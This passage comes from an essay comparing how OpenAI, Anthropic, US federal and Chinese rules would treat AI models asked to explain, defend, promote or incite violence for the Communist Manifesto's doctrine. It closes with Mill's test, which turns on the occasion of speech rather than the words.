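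OpenAI's policy, unlike the Chinese measures, requires a model to disclose omissions made to comply with local law. If the law requires the model to leave out something OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model has to tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why, so the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

### One doctrine, four requests

The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) is a good test of these rules. Marx and Engels argued that workers should take control of the state and abolish private ownership of land and factories, and said openly that this would require force. A user might ask a model to explain the doctrine, make the strongest case for it, write a leaflet promoting it, or urge readers to commit violence for it. The table shows how each set of rules appears to apply to these requests.

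| Rules | Explain | Strongest case | Leaflet | Urge violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Mostly allowed; unclear if it endorses force | Allowed for a broad audience | Banned |
| Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed for "most viewpoints" | Unclear | Banned by its usage policy |
| US order | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| China | Allowed in approved terms | Depends on the target | Banned if aimed at the Chinese state | Banned |

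Nobody's rules prevent an explanation, though a Chinese model and an American one would probably explain the doctrine differently.

The strongest case for communism is hard for a model to make, because Marx and Engels thought that the ruling class would never give up its property peacefully. If a model leaves that claim out, it is arguing for democratic socialism instead, but if it argues for the claim sincerely, it may be endorsing an agenda that promotes violence. OpenAI's examples don't settle whether a model may do this. OpenAI permits a defence of Stalin, whose government killed millions, but forbids a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer. The most plausible reading is that a model may argue about a violent movement's merits but may not recruit for it. OpenAI would do better to state this explicitly, because "extremist agenda" could otherwise cover a good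 deal of political philosophy.

Whether OpenAI's rules allow the leaflet depends on its audience. Models can write persuasive political material for the general public, but not material designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI's examples of requests to refuse include one for posts that stir anti-government feeling among young British adults by emphasising their economic anxieties. Socialist leaflets normally address workers and emphasise their economic anxieties, so a strict reading would rule out most of them. A leaflet about national decline that addressed everyone would be more likely to be allowed. The rule applies to every ideology, but it seems to restrict movements that organise by class, religion or age more than others. Anthropic's trait against propaganda could exclude both leaflets, while its promise to give the best case for most viewpoints could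 permit either. Users can't predict from the published rules whether a model will write these leaflets.

The US order would allow even a federal employee's chatbot to write the leaflet, because the user asked for the partisan judgement. The order would matter more if a developer had deliberately trained a model to write leaflets for one side only. Under the Chinese measures, the answer depends on whom the revolution would overthrow. A 1940s-style leaflet urging peasants to rise against their landlords is consistent with the state's official history, but the same leaflet about today's officials would be incitement to subversion. The measures don't define incitement, so a cautious provider has good reason to also refuse to make the strongest case for such a revolt.

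The companies and China all forbid direct calls to violence. American law is more permissive towards human speakers. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Companies are free to be stricter, with good reason, because a model can't judge how its readers will react. None of the rules covers what a model should do about resistance to a government that leaves no peaceful alternative, which was Walker's situation. It seems reasonable to let a model discuss when such resistance is justified but not tell anyone to begin it.

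In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that the press should be free to print the opinion that private property is robbery, but that the state could punish someone for handing out the same opinion on a placard to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His test depends more on the occasion than on the words, and a model usually has only the words. A developer who wants to follow Mill would therefore let the model write the placard's argument for a general reader, and have it refuse when the request mentions the mob or the house.
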